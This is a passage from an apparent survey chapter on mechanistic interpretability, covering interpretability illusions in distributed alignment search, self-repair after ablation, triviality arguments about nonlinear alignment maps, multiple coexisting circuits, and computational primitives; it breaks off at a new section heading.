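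Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They call the first unit *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. A search like DAS, which optimizes directions to change the answer, can easily find a mixture of the two.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using the task with the sentence about Mary and John, where the model relies partly on the order in which the names first appear. They used DAS to find a direction for this order in an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They found another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each attention and MLP layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 percent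 means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that later weights cancel, and copying the layer's whole state slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. For the first test, the researchers removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the relevant attention heads, because no part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original MLP direction.

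Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a method that edits facts by changing a layer's weights. This may explain why that method works even on layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look like an illusion. They use a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and patching along the diagonal of the first two gives (3, 2, 1). Both patches change the output to 5. Makelov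 and colleagues regard the third unit as the genuine pathway and the diagonal as the illusion.

Wu and colleagues remove the part of the third unit's direction that the output weights cancel, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction keeps only 20 percent of its effect.

That calculation uses a direction shorter than 1, whereas a patch along a subspace normally uses directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger, but it restores the output to 5. The test still can't identify the illusion in this network, with or without rescaling. Once we remove the diagonal's disconnected part, the rest also gives 5 if we rescale it. If we don't, it gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction without rescaling.

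Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions exchange roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's units with the residual stream. The argument that one direction is genuine therefore relies on treating the model's components as meaningful units, which is an assumption about its primitives.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, and they routinely see much higher values in their own work, such as around 85 percent for a larger model on a different task. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually share a task, and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change the prediction. The low rate is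 a good reason not to claim that this direction stores the order of the names, but it doesn't explain why part of a layer has an effect of 46.7 percent when the whole layer has an effect of −8 percent.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when one part of a change of state can have a larger effect than the whole change. If we split the change into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole, at least approximately for small changes. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction. In the film-review example, the part along one diagonal raises the second unit by 0.5, the part along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), lowers it by 0.5, and the whole swap leaves it at zero.

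The control is to copy the whole state at the same place, since this involves no training. In six small language models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one model's processing of a film review, copying the whole state at the verb had 9 percent of the effect of changing the entire input, while copying only the DAS direction had 86 percent.

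Much of the excess comes from the training objective. DAS usually rewards any increase in the probability of the predicted answer. Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, but DAS typically moved the answer 1.6 to 3 times as far, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the same kind of direction to match the effect of changing the input, the result was typically within about 3 percent of that effect.

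A larger effect is not in itself better evidence that a direction isolates a property. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures only whether the answer changed, so it can hide how much larger the effect is. Even if copying a layer's whole state has no effect, the layer might contain two pathways that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible in as many layers as their results suggest.

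### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also fail in the opposite way and make an important component look unimportant. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and a later layer adds 1, for a total of 4. When we remove the first layer, the later one adds 3 instead of 1, so the score falls only to 3. The first layer therefore appears to contribute only 1, although it contributed 3 in the normal run.

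McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner plays. For each layer they calculated the *direct effect*, the amount the layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer without passing through later layers. They also measured the *total effect* by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting the rest of the network respond.

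The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, and some later MLP layers lowered the preferred answer's score less than they had. The model was not trained with components deliberately switched off, so such training can't explain why it learned to compensate.

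Those results come from one model, but the effect also occurs in others. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text. They found that compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and that it sometimes exceeded the effect the ablation had removed.

To detect compensation, researchers can compare direct and total effects, ablate the earlier and later layers together, or repeat the original ablation with later layers fixed at their original outputs. In the numerical example, fixing the later layer at 1 makes the score fall by 3. None of these methods gives a single correct measure of importance. The direct effect leaves out whatever a layer contributes by supplying information to later layers, and fixing those layers may combine activations that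 never occur together naturally.

### Parts that matter for only one behaviour

An ablation that damages one behaviour and leaves others intact also does not show that the component exists for that behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of inference on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles whose design is completely known. They simulated the chip, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked after each removal whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

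Removing certain transistors prevented only one of the games from starting. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Yet the usual logic of lesion studies would classify the ones that stopped only one game when removed as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

Suppose three programs use the same binary adder to compute 1 + 2, 4 + 2 and 1 + 3. If we remove the part that carries a 1 from the lowest column to the next, the first two programs still work, because neither has two ones in the lowest column. The third now gives 2 instead of 4. If we tested only these three programs, we might mistake the removed part for a "third-program unit".

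More examples would correct that description, because without the carry the circuit gets every sum of two odd numbers wrong. We would learn more by changing the carry's value than by removing it. If we force the carry to 1 while the circuit computes 1 + 2, the answer is 5, since a carry into the second column adds two. We could predict both results from the description "carries from the lowest column", but neither from "needed by the third program".

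The same control applies to a group of attention heads whose removal affects only one of the tasks tested. Researchers need to test more tasks on which the rival descriptions of the heads predict different results, and to substitute activations as well as remove them. Researchers can also check the methods themselves against the microprocessor's true design, but no such design exists for a trained language model.

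### The evidence that different claims need

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often draw conclusions of a stronger kind than their evidence supports. They use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

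- An *observational* question asks whether some activations differ between the prompts that the model refuses and those that it answers. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer.
- An *interventional* question asks whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. A positive result supports a claim about that change under the conditions tested.
- A *counterfactual* question concerns a particular case. For example, given a prompt that tricked the model into complying, which change to its activations would have made it refuse?

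Activation patching usually measures an average effect across prompts. Suppose a patch raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 in 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 40 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers. The average effect is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the average alone what the patch did to any particular prompt.

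On this view, patching can show that changing a component is *sufficient* to shift the output, on average, for the prompts tested. It does not show that the component is *necessary*, because another pathway might have the same effect, nor that it is the only mechanism. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to patch in both directions. One experiment copies a state from a normal run into a run on altered input to see whether this restores the behaviour. The other copies a state from the altered run into the normal one to see whether this disrupts it. If the first patch restores the behaviour but the second doesn't disrupt it, the network may have a backup pathway.

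Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about the activations themselves. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. If the computation involves no randomness, any difference between the two runs is due to the change.

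As Joshi and colleagues point out, a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed. In the example of the compensating layers, removing the first layer lowers the correct answer's score by 1 point if the later layer may respond and by 3 points if it may not. If the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 2 points, the first layer is necessary for that answer only if the later layer is held fixed. Similarly, to ask what would have happened without the model's "tendency to refuse", we need an alignment map that specifies which activations to change and which to leave alone.

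In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims and found that about half could be read as a stronger kind of claim than the method supported. Some papers described patching results with phrases such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The classification depends on what such words commonly imply. Many researchers may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe succeeded, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous language than of mistaken findings.

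## Whether a network implements one algorithm or many

Interchange interventions test whether a network implements an algorithm using an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. For the thirteen-unit network, the map was simple because two hidden units together recorded whether x₁ equals x₂. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows maps that rotate a layer's activations. If we allow still more complicated maps, more algorithms will pass the test, and eventually we may learn nothing about the network from a pass. Philosophers had already met this problem when asking what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

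### Triviality arguments

On a simple view, an object implements a computation if we can match its physical states with the states of the computation, so that each change in the object corresponds to a step of the computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this view makes implementation trivial, because almost any object would implement any computation.

For example, the equality circuit processes the input (1, 0, 1, 1) in three stages. It receives the input, finds that the first pair differs and the second matches, and answers "no". A stone warming in the sun passes through 15, 16 and 17 degrees. If we match these three temperatures with the circuit's three stages, the stone goes through every step of the computation in the right order.

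David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must correspond to the parts of the computation, and so must the causal relations among them. The stone fails both requirements. It has no separate part for b₁ (the variable that records whether x₁ equals x₂), and nothing about it determines what the answer would have been if b₁ had been 1. In the circuit, the answer would have been "yes". Constructive abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's requirements, because each variable has its own units and we test what happens when we change them.

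### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that triviality returns if the alignment map can be any invertible function. To swap a variable under such a map φ, a researcher uses φ to translate the base's and the source's activations into new coordinates, copies the variable's coordinate from source to base, and translates the result back into activations. If φ is a rotation, this is the swap DAS performs.

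The theorem says that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five conditions, there is a φ under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. It covers every intervention that copies values from other runs, including runs that contain swaps of their own. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could list them one by one. This is true of texts, which are finite strings from a fixed vocabulary, and of digital images.
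- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets this condition if its numbers have unlimited precision.
- Every layer can produce every answer. For each answer, some state of the layer (whether or not any input produces it) makes the rest of the network prefer that answer to all others. Language models with large vocabularies can violate this condition in theory, but they seem to meet it in practice.
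- The network is large enough. Each variable can have a unit to itself, in an order that fits the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The thirteen-unit network violates the second condition, since (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set its first hidden row to zero. We could rule out a comparison of x₁ with x₃ because of that loss of information. We can't rule out algorithms this way if a network keeps all the information in its input.

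The two-unit network that computes "x₁ and x₂" does meet the conditions. It answers "true" if the sum of its hidden units, h₁ + h₂, exceeds 1.8. Suppose someone proposes a roundabout algorithm for the same task. It first computes a variable d, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and then answers "true" if x₁ is 1 and d is 0. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. We can construct a map that makes it pass every swap:

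1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Let φ translate the hidden state of each input into its number written twice, so that the state for (1, 0) becomes (3, 3). The first coordinate stands for d and the second is spare. Either coordinate identifies the input, so we can always look up d from the first.
2. Take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. In the algorithm, x₁ stays 1 and d becomes 0, so it predicts "true". In the network, swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3).
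3. No input produces (1, 3), so we can translate it back into any unused hidden state. We choose h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2. Their sum is 4, and the network answers "true".
4. There are eleven other mixed pairs of numbers. The algorithm predicts "true" for two of them and "false" for nine. For each pair, we choose another unused hidden state that gives the predicted answer.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is now 100 percent, which no rotation could achieve. For the swap in step 2, even the best direction raises h₁ + h₂ only from 1.28 to about 1.35. Swapping the whole layer doesn't help either, because the network then outputs the source's answer, "false".

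The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable, φ can give every state that occurs its own number in each coordinate. The spare unit records the earlier variables for the next layer. Unused states never run out, because if a state produces an answer by a clear margin, a small enough change to the state doesn't change the answer. Uncountably many states therefore produce each answer.

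In this construction, the map carries out the proposed algorithm. To choose the state (2, 2), we had to run that algorithm ourselves and then find a state that makes the network output its answer. After the swap, the network contributes only its ability to output "true" or "false". The map still formally meets Chalmers's requirements, because each variable has its own coordinate and every change has the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

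### What flexible maps do in practice

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it. To test what training can find, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. For the first, they left the units as they are and searched for the best ones to swap. The second is linear, like the rotations in DAS. The third is a reversible neural network, a nonlinear network whose every step can be undone exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes it more flexible.

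They began with the equality task, where each of the four objects is a list of four numbers. They trained a three-layer network with 16 units per layer to over 99 percent accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA of the equality circuit was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which a researcher would normally take as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. With the reversible network as the map, the IIA was close to its maximum in all three layers, so the apparent location depended on the choice of map.

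The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80 percent in the first layer of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. As the networks trained, the IIA of simpler maps gradually rose to match that of the most flexible ones.

None of the maps worked for the algorithm that copies the first object into its intermediate variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50 percent, about chance for a task with two possible answers. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers contain the first object's identity, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that the reversible network used as the map was not powerful enough. A possible reason is that, after the swap, the answer depends on whether the source's first object equals the base's second object. The network has not compared those two objects in either run, so the map would have to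 do it.

The required maps seem to be strikingly hard to find only for this algorithm, although Geiger and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from these experiments. The reversible networks had little trouble with the equality circuit, or with a version that computes only the first comparison separately.

The language-model experiments used the task of naming the recipient, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned.

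Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, yet a flexible map reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. It did less well on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because their activations lay mostly along a few directions after training, which would make the relevant information harder to extract.

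The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to master the task at around step 3,000. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, IIA was near-perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to that level only once the model was fully trained.

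The results on models that can't do the task go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve it. Strictly speaking, no algorithm for a task can be an abstraction of a network that fails at it. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing under any map, so the network still gives its wrong answer. A perfect IIA on an untrained model is therefore possible only because the test mostly pairs different inputs. The untrained layers have learned nothing about giving and receiving, so the map must have learned to recognise the order of the names and produce a state that leads to the right name. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside its IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do, shows when the network can't do the task itself.

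In these tests, the maps worked on sentences they had not been trained on, but the IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The numbering in the proof is an extreme case of the same weakness. It assigns a state to each input and each swap individually, and the entries for old names don't determine the entries for new ones.

### Many circuits in one small network

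Several algorithms can also fit one network for reasons other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exactly one of A and B". They looked for explanations in two ways.

First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the interpretations of its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that are consistent with the activations. There were 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

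Second, they began with two algorithms and searched for units that could implement them. One algorithm combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other combines "A without B" with "B without A". They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. These mappings use the network's own units, without any rotation or reversible network, so restricting researchers to linear maps would not remove this kind of ambiguity.

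Some of the first count comes from describing every unit as a gate with two values. Suppose a unit computes A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat any value above 0.5 as "on", the unit computes "A or B". If we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes "A and B". Both descriptions fit the activations, but we don't have to choose between them if we describe the unit with a three-valued variable. A network with spare capacity may also compute the same thing twice, so several circuits can coexist in it. So more than one of the theories in each count can be true.

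The second count is harder to dismiss, because each of the 159 mappings also predicts the effects of swaps. Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks with hidden layers of different widths. As the width grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

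Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. This suggests that some of the ambiguity in the simplest networks comes from capacity that the task doesn't need.

An exhaustive search is impossible in larger networks, so Méloux and colleagues trained an image classifier to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, which were three units wide. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced these layers' output. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole classifier has at least 3,209. This is good evidence that multiple circuits can persist in larger networks with more complex inputs, but it isn't evidence about how many different algorithms a language model implements.

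Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would settle which explanation is correct. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they see no reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit. They suggest that requiring researchers to account for the parts they leave out would exclude some candidates. They also consider no longer requiring a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having a second successful explanation is not a problem if the aim is only to predict or control a network.

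### Comparing algorithms without naming them

We can ask whether two networks use the same algorithm even if we can't identify it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this question *interpretive equivalence*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every possible network, so researchers estimate the answer from samples. For each of two models, they make a variant by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The two results should be equally common if both models use the same algorithm, but if the algorithms differ, each model should usually be closer to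 its own variant.

Each round consists of one comparison for each model, and a comparison scores 1 if the variant is at least as close. If S is the average total per round, which lies between 0 and 2, then

congruity = 1 − |S − 1|

If the variants win half the time, S and congruity are both 1. If they always win, S is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the measure also seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

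They then applied it to language models on the task of naming the recipient. Earlier researchers had found that two GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. The congruity scores largely agreed with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models unexpectedly resembled a GPT-2 model. If this result holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

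The method doesn't require choosing an algorithm, but it still involves some of the choices that Méloux and colleagues found to be ambiguous. To make the variants, researchers must already know which components can change without affecting the algorithm, and for the language models that knowledge came from circuits identified in earlier work. The distance measure also depends only on how well a linear function of one model's representations predicts the other's. Two models that share an algorithm but encode its variables in different nonlinear ways might therefore score as dissimilar.

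### Limiting the alignment map

The most common response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This restriction was enough to exclude the roundabout algorithm in the two-unit network. It also fits what Sutter and colleagues observed in the Pythia models, where linear maps succeeded only as the models learned the task. An independent reason for the restriction is that a later layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction.

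But networks don't have to encode everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) to repeat lists of symbols. In some of these networks, the direction of a vector encodes which symbol occurred and its size encodes the position. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, so swapping a linear subspace can't change one without changing the other. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model where researchers have found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable, but most of the searches looked only for linear encodings, which weakens this as evidence that such models don't use nonlinear ones.

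The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that linear maps may miss variables the network uses, while unrestricted maps can find any variable in almost any network. Even the linear maps' IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

One compromise is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who use probes have tried this with control tasks and description lengths, but never agreed on how much added accuracy should justify a more complex probe. Sutter and colleagues see no principled answer for alignment maps either, and recommend deciding case by case.

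Even without a fixed exchange rate, we can learn something by training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. For the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map did about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, so its success is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. The linear map did much better on the trained network. The difference between the two scores, like a probe's selectivity, helps separate what the network learned in training from what the map can do by itself, but it doesn't show that the trained network implements only one algorithm.

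### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They define a *translation* as a description of a causal model with new variables, so that each state of the old variables corresponds to exactly one state of the new ones. In their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an *abstraction under translation* of the network, meaning a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. DAS roughly tests whether this holds when only rotations are allowed as translations. If we allow every translation, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that a network that meets the five conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

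Their second equality circuit shows how strange a permitted translation can be. It has two internal variables: d₁, which records whether x₁ equals x₂, and d₂, which is the final answer computed from all four inputs. To recover the original variables, we set b₁ = d₁ and let b₂ be 1 if d₁ equals d₂ and 0 otherwise. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", then d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0, so b₂ is 0, which correctly indicates that the second pair differs.

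Interventions can also be translated, but less simply. To set b₁ to 0 in the second circuit, we have to fix d₁ at 0 and also give d₂ a new mechanism, which outputs 1 if x₃ and x₄ differ and 0 if they match. Many people would say that the second circuit doesn't really implement the first, since none of its variables compares x₃ with x₄ separately.

Geiger and colleagues reply that the network does implement the first circuit, but that the circuit may not be a good explanation of what the network does. They think a translation that predicts the effect of every intervention could hardly be improved on if we cared about only one network, at one time, on a fully specified set of inputs. But normally we have seen only a small sample of a network's behaviour. We want to know how it will respond to new inputs and how it will change with further training, and we often can't say exactly what its task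 includes.

One example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of facial expressions show the same relation. If she uses the equality circuit and can also tell "up" from "down", she should succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to feed the new objects into the same comparison. If she fails, she may have a variable for "same expression" but not one for "same" in general.

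This asks for more than a high IIA on the inputs used to find the variable. The map that failed on new names fails the stronger test, while some of the variables that Huang and colleagues located with linear maps pass it, since they helped to predict a language model's errors after a change of currency or language. Generalisation is a better criterion than linearity in one respect, because it could also support a nonlinear map if the map worked on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between kinds of systems and tasks. (Some philosophers would restrict the maps to *natural* variables instead, which requires an account of what makes a variable natural.)

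Accepting every translation as implementation makes it hard to say when a network has made a mistake, and generalisation alone doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a network follows the equality circuit except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. We would like to say that its variable misrepresents this pair, but we could instead propose an algorithm that counts the pair as a match and fits the network perfectly. If we always preferred the perfect fit, no network could ever make a mistake by the standards of its own algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow that a simpler algorithm with a slightly worse fit may explain more.

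They also say that an unrestricted translation guarantees perfect control of the network, and that the theorem's proof shows how to achieve it. That seems too generous, because this kind of control is possible whatever the network computes internally. In the two-unit network, we controlled the answer by working it out ourselves and choosing a hidden state that produces it, which is much like overwriting the output.

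Generalisation to new inputs also cannot always decide between two algorithms. The two equality circuits give the same answer on every input, so no new input could distinguish them, but further training might. Suppose a network learns a new rule for when the first pair counts as a match. In the original circuit, only the mechanism of b₁ has to change, whereas in the second circuit both d₁ and d₂ have to change, because d₂ makes its own comparison of x₁ and x₂. It would be evidence for the original circuit if the network's answers and its record of the first comparison always changed together, even in training that rewarded only the answers. Davies wanted similar evidence from speakers who revise a rule of their language.

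## Computational primitives and how they are identified

Comparing x₃ with x₄ is a basic step in one of the two equality circuits but not in the other. Which circuit has the right primitives depends on what makes a step basic, and researchers use "primitive" in at least three senses.

Some operations are primitive because the architecture supplies them. A transformer is built from weighted sums, simple functions such as ReLU, and attention. Every network with the same architecture has these operations, so we can't learn from a list of them what a particular network has learned.

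An operation can also be primitive because the network learned it and reuses it in many tasks, much as a program calls the same subroutine from several places. Checking whether two things are the same might be such an operation. The thirteen-unit network does this for two pairs, using separate weights for each, so it has two mechanisms that do the same job. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it can reuse a single mechanism.

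Finally, a primitive can be the smallest unit in the shortest adequate description of the network. What counts as adequate depends on what the description is for. "The number of ones is even" is enough to predict the network's outputs, but a description that must also predict what happens when we swap h₁ and h₂ needs a variable for each comparison.

### Pylyshyn's tests

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn faced a similar problem in models of human thought. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same primitive operations. He used *functional architecture* to mean a system's fixed set of primitive operations, together with its ways of storing symbols and ordering steps.

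Suppose two machines look up telephone numbers. One has to move along a tape cell by cell, while the other uses the name to calculate where the number is stored and goes straight there. They return the same numbers, but only the first machine slows down as the list grows. Going straight to a stored item is a basic operation for the second machine, whereas the first would need a long program to imitate it. So the two machines can't run the same algorithm.

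Pylyshyn therefore proposed *complexity equivalence* as a test. If two systems are strongly equivalent, the time or other resources they need should vary with the input in the same way. His other test was *cognitive penetrability*. If people's beliefs or goals can change how an operation behaves, in a way that makes sense given those beliefs or goals, then the operation is not part of the functional architecture.

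In a dispute about mental images, Pylyshyn used this test to argue that people have no fixed operation for scanning them. People who have memorised a map take longer to shift their attention between places that are farther apart on the imagined map, which might suggest that such an operation is built in. But Pylyshyn reported that distance stopped mattering when people imagined a light going off at one place and coming on at another. He concluded that people in the first task had been using their knowledge of what scanning is like.

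Timing is of little use with a transformer, because it does the same arithmetic for easy and hard predictions from texts of the same length. Researchers have to rely on its errors and internal states instead. Penetrability is a more useful test for transformers. No prompt can change what a ReLU does, but an instruction might change how a model chooses a name in the sentence about Mary and John. A learned operation that no prompt could alter would also count as primitive, so by this test training can create primitives.

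### Features as cases and features as primitives

Interpretability researchers often define features as the primitives of a network's algorithm. In practice, they usually call a property a feature if the network represents it and changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. This weaker condition covers a range from single memorised inputs, through classes of inputs that the network treats alike, to actual primitives.

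Suppose a network correctly names the objects in twenty pictures of the red and blue eggs and cubes. We could describe it with a list of the twenty pictures and answers, with four cases (one for each type of object), or with two variables for colour and shape and a step that combines them. All three descriptions fit the twenty pictures. The list predicts nothing about a new picture, while the four cases predict the answer for a new picture of a blue cube. The two variables also predict that damage to the network's detection of blue will affect eggs and cubes alike.

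A description by cases can still be useful. Software testers divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then test a few from each class. Researchers could test a network the same way if they knew which inputs it treats alike. A list may even be the shortest description of some knowledge, such as celebrities' birthdays, which a network could not calculate from any rule. However, it is a mistake to present a case as a primitive, which is easy to do with latents from wide SAEs, such as the one for blue cubes.

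The best-supported claims about primitives concern small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. Even so, researchers have had to revise their account of what one layer does in networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, and that people can understand in isolation what each direction stands for. If so, a complete catalogue of directions would nearly explain the network. There is good evidence that many properties have directions, but that is a much weaker claim, and there are several reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis.

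Programs use variables that stand for nothing in their inputs or outputs, such as a counter for how often a step has been repeated. A researcher who looked for what the inputs that activate the counter most strongly have in common would probably find nothing. A catalogue of features can also postpone the explanation. If a network has a direction for Arabic, we still don't know whether it recognises Arabic by its letters or by its grammar.

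The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can use knowledge without explicitly representing it, since otherwise there would be a regress. A chess program might store the rule for how knights move, but some process has to apply the rule. If that process needed a stored rule as well, the chain would never end. At some point the system must simply behave in the right way, and Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Tacit knowledge in Evans's sense is more demanding, because it requires a separate state for each axiom. Similarly, a program that prefers a move after searching thousands of continuations may have no single state that represents its reason.

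A defender could give up the claim that people can understand every direction and keep the claim that directions are the network's main internal format. This version is testable, and the recurrent networks that encode position in the length of a vector are evidence against it. Even if it were true of language models, a list of directions would give only the variables. It would leave out the learned operations that connect them, which depend on the weights.

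### Networks compiled from known programs

The easiest way to check a method for finding primitives is to try it on a network whose program we already know. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. On the text "xaxa", it takes two steps:

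1. It marks each *x* with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. An attention head averages the marks at the current and earlier positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

A method fails this test if it misses the marks or the average and instead finds, for example, a separate detector for each string of letters. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because Tracr gives each variable its own units, which most training doesn't do. For InterpBench, introduced in 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues used interchange interventions to train each network to implement a known circuit, so the weights look more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do.

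A method that finds a different program from the one compiled into a network has not necessarily failed either. Méloux and colleagues showed that a small network can implement several algorithms at once, so the method may have found another program that the network also implements. No one can compile a large language model as a test case, because no one knows how to write the program.

### Splitting the weights

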